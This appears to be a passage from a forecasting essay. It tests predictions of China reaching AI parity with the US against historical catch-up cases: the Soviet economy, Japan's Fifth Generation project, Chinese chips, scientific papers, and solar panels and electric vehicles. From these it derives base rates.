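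Lenz's *When will China's GDP overtake the US?* puts 2026 GDP at $20.65 trillion for China and $31.82 trillion for the United States, so China's is 65 per cent of America's. To catch up in 2028, China's GDP in dollars would have to grow about 24 per cent a year faster than America's for two years, so the 2028 forecast will almost certainly fail.

### Self-sufficiency in chips

Made in China 2025, an industrial plan from 2015, set a goal of 70 per cent self-sufficiency in semiconductors by 2025, according to CSET. This was a target rather than a forecast, so it shows planners' hopes more than their expectations. The simplest measure of self-sufficiency is the value of chips made in China divided by the value of chips bought there. TechInsights' *McClean Report November 2025* (2025) forecast $33.6 billion of production in a $183 billion market, or 18 per cent, even counting foreign-owned factories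 in China.

Other estimates of the domestic share are higher. Wei Shaojun of Tsinghua University put it at 41.4 per cent in 2022, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Goals of 'Made in China 2025' Are Unachievable*, and TrendForce (2026) cites a Nikkei figure of 33 per cent for 2024. Both are far below the 70 per cent target, but that target may have been narrower than most foreigners thought. According to FAB·BOOK, an online book, it applied to "core basic components and key basic materials" and excluded the most advanced chips.

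In 2020, the research firm IC Insights calculated that China was on course to reach only a third of its target, or about 23 per cent, according to Ye in *China to fall short of Made in China 2025 localisation target*. The actual figure was even lower. US restrictions on sales of advanced AI chips cannot fully explain the shortfall, because IC Insights predicted it two years before they were introduced.

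The bottleneck in China's drive for chip self-sufficiency was equipment and the experience needed to build and run it. Nikkei Asia's *‘Made in China’ chip drive falls far short of 70% self-sufficiency* blamed the shortfall on delays in getting machines. Oxford Economics' *Roadblocks to China’s chip self-sufficiency dream* (2025) predicts that equipment and materials will keep full self-sufficiency out of reach for some time, but adds that foreign restrictions have strengthened China's resolve. Chinese toolmakers did beat one target, supplying 35 per cent of the chipmaking equipment used in China in 2025 against a goal of 30 per cent, according to TrendForce's *China’s Domestic Chip Equipment Adoption Beats 2025 Target at 35%* (2026).

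### Soviet output in American textbooks

In the 1961 edition of his economics textbook, Paul Samuelson estimated that Soviet national output was about half of America's and growing faster. He thought it could overtake America's as early as 1984 or as late as 1997. By the 1980 edition, those dates had moved to 2002 and 2012, according to Marginal Revolution's *Soviet Growth & American Textbooks* (2010). Soviet output was still well behind when the country broke up in 1991.

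The method assumes that the difference between the two growth rates stays constant:

years until crossing = ln(leader's output ÷ follower's output) ÷ difference in growth rates

Starting from half the American level, Soviet output had to grow about three percentage points a year faster than American output to overtake it in 1984, or about two points faster to overtake it in 1997. At those rates, it would have reached 72 to 89 per cent of the American level by 1980. But Levy and Peart (2011), in *Soviet growth and American textbooks*, found that the textbooks kept the ratio constant for two decades while still reporting faster Soviet growth. A rival textbook by McConnell put Soviet output at half the American level in both 1963 and 1990. Anyone who compared old and new editions could have seen that the gap was not closing.

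Levy and Peart attribute the error partly to an assumption that the Soviet economy used its resources efficiently. On that assumption, a country that invested a larger share of its output would grow faster. Simon's *On the Soviet-American Macroeconomic Competition* also explains the outcome mainly by low Soviet efficiency. Two textbook writers further to the left, Lorie Tarshis and Robert Heilbroner, avoided the error because they described in more detail how the Soviet economy worked and were more tentative about it.

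### Japan's Fifth Generation computers

In October 1981 the Japanese government announced a ten-year project to build computers that could converse, learn and draw inferences. The computer scientist Edward Feigenbaum and the writer Pamela McCorduck warned that this technology would give Japan an "unequivocal advantage over the rest of the world", perhaps by the mid-1990s. They based the warning on Japan's published plans and on visits to the project. In *The fifth generation* (1984), they gave no measure for judging which country was ahead.

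Japan's Fifth Generation computer project missed many of its goals and produced technology that the country's own computer industry did not want, according to a June 1992 New York Times report reproduced in Watkins's *The Fifth Generation Project in Japan*. The government offered the software free to anyone. Ishikawa (1993), in *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project*, put the cost at 54 billion yen, or $417 million, and the staff at about 100 young engineers.

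The project had kept to a plan that looked sensible in 1982 while the computer industry moved in another direction. The AI researcher John McCarthy had pointed out a different weakness in his *Review of Feigenbaum and McCorduck* (1983). He expected the project to build parallel machines, which was ordinary engineering, but doubted that it would meet its larger goals in ten years, because common-sense reasoning required scientific discoveries that nobody could schedule. When he visited and asked who was working on common sense, the answer was "no-one".

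Partly in response to the warning, American companies formed a joint research consortium and the Defense Department began a large programme of its own. Those efforts probably did little to make the Japanese project fail, since its problems were mostly internal.

### Where China did overtake

The Royal Society's *Knowledge, networks and nations* (2011) forecast that China would publish more scientific papers than the United States "some time before 2020". Its straight-line projection of data from Elsevier's Scopus database showed that this could happen "as early as 2013". It happened in 2016, within the broader forecast but three years after the earliest date. China published 426,000 papers that year and the United States 409,000, according to Scientific American's *China Declared World’s Largest Producer of Scientific Articles*.

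Leydesdorff (2011), in *World Shares of Publications of the USA, EU-27, and China*, used a different database, the Web of Science, and forecast that China would overtake the United States after 2020. But China had led in research articles in that database since 2018, according to Zhu and Liu (2020) in *Comparing like with like*, so the forecast was too late. China was still second in 2019 if every type of document was counted, including summaries of conference talks. Results also differed by field, with China leading in engineering papers but not in biomedical ones in 2018, according to NCSES, the US government's science statistics agency.

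Much of the disagreement came from the data. Leydesdorff calculated that the American lead in 2010 was about five percentage points of world output in Scopus and 15 in the Web of Science. Elsevier's staff then explained that many American addresses in the public version of Scopus gave a state but no country, so searches missed them and made China look closer than it was.

China rose at least as dramatically in solar panels and electric vehicles. It already made 40 per cent of the world's solar cells in 2008, according to Rhodium Group's *Was Made in China 2025 Successful?*, a study for the US Chamber of Commerce. The study found that Chinese companies advanced most in industries that needed a lot of capital, had a large domestic market (often with state support), or were too new to have an established leader.

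Electric vehicles and chips were both priorities of the Made in China 2025 plan. *Made in China 2025* (2025), from the Chinese business school CKGSB, judges that China met most of the plan's goals, while Rhodium Group still finds Chinese companies behind in many of the sectors the plan targeted. The plan appears to have worked in electric vehicles but not in chips, so neither industry alone is enough to judge it by.

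### Which cases resemble frontier AI

Three features of frontier AI matter for the comparison. The leader is still improving fast, know-how spreads quickly between countries, and American allies control the most advanced chips and the machines that make them, which are an essential input. The table gives a rough judgement of each case.

| Case | Leader moving fast | Know-how spreads quickly | Rival's side controls a key input | Challenger overtook |
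|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese chips | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Japanese computing | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Chinese economy | Moderately | Partly | Partly | Not yet |
| Soviet economy | Moderately | No | No | No |
| Scientific papers | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Solar panels and electric vehicles | No established leader | Yes | No | Yes |
| Frontier AI | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not yet |

No past case has all three features. China overtook the leader in fields that were new or where the leader was growing slowly. For instance, American output in the Web of Science grew by about 3 per cent a year between 2000 and 2019, while China's grew by 16 per cent. This pattern is weak evidence against parity in AI by 2028, because such patterns are easy to find in a few cases once the results are known.

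Chipmaking is probably the closest comparison to AI, though it makes China's chances in AI look worse than they are. Foreign chips do not count towards China's self-sufficiency target, but a Chinese laboratory can train a model on imported, rented or smuggled ones. A forecaster who has already lowered the probability of parity because of the compute shortage should not lower it again because China missed that target.

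National output and paper counts change more slowly than rankings of AI models, so a country that moves ahead usually stays ahead for years. These cases are therefore a better guide to whether China will reach lasting parity with the United States in AI than to whether a Chinese model will top a ranking on some day before 2029.

### From cases to a base rate

Five of the cases had a date or target set in advance, and of these only the Royal Society's forecast for scientific papers came true. By Laplace's rule of succession, the next such forecast has a 29 per cent chance of coming true, though other ways of counting are just as reasonable.

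| Way of counting | Came true | Chance next time |
|---|---|---|
| Dated forecasts and targets, with "before 2020" as the deadline for papers | 1 of 5 | 29% |
| The same, with 2013 as the deadline for papers | 0 of 5 | 14% |
| The first count without chips, because 70 per cent was a target | 1 of 4 | 33% |
| All seven fields, counting any overtaking so far | 3 of 7 | 44% |

The answer triples from the second row to the last without any new evidence. Even if the five cases in the first row were a random sample, one success would be consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 1 to 72 per cent. But fame influenced which cases are in this sample too. Samuelson's forecasts are well known because they were so wrong and because economists who disliked his politics enjoyed retelling them. A forecaster could also count each edition of Samuelson's textbook as a separate failure, or add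 Leydesdorff's forecast, which failed in the opposite direction.

Most of these forecasts also looked further ahead, at least eight years, whereas the end of 2028 is about two years away. The Royal Society's early date was also about two years away, but the crossing came after five years. That is the closest comparison, but it is a single case.

These few cases are still useful for testing extreme forecasts. A forecaster whose trend line gives an 80 per cent chance of parity needs to explain why AI will escape the slowing growth, bottlenecks and faulty data that made earlier forecasts wrong. If the forecast is 1 per cent, it has to be squared with China's success in research papers, solar panels and electric vehicles. Either forecaster might reasonably move some way towards the middle. But the cases cannot show whether 12 or 28 per cent, the figures from the worked example for the Epoch Capabilities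 Index, is closer to the truth, because both are consistent with this record.
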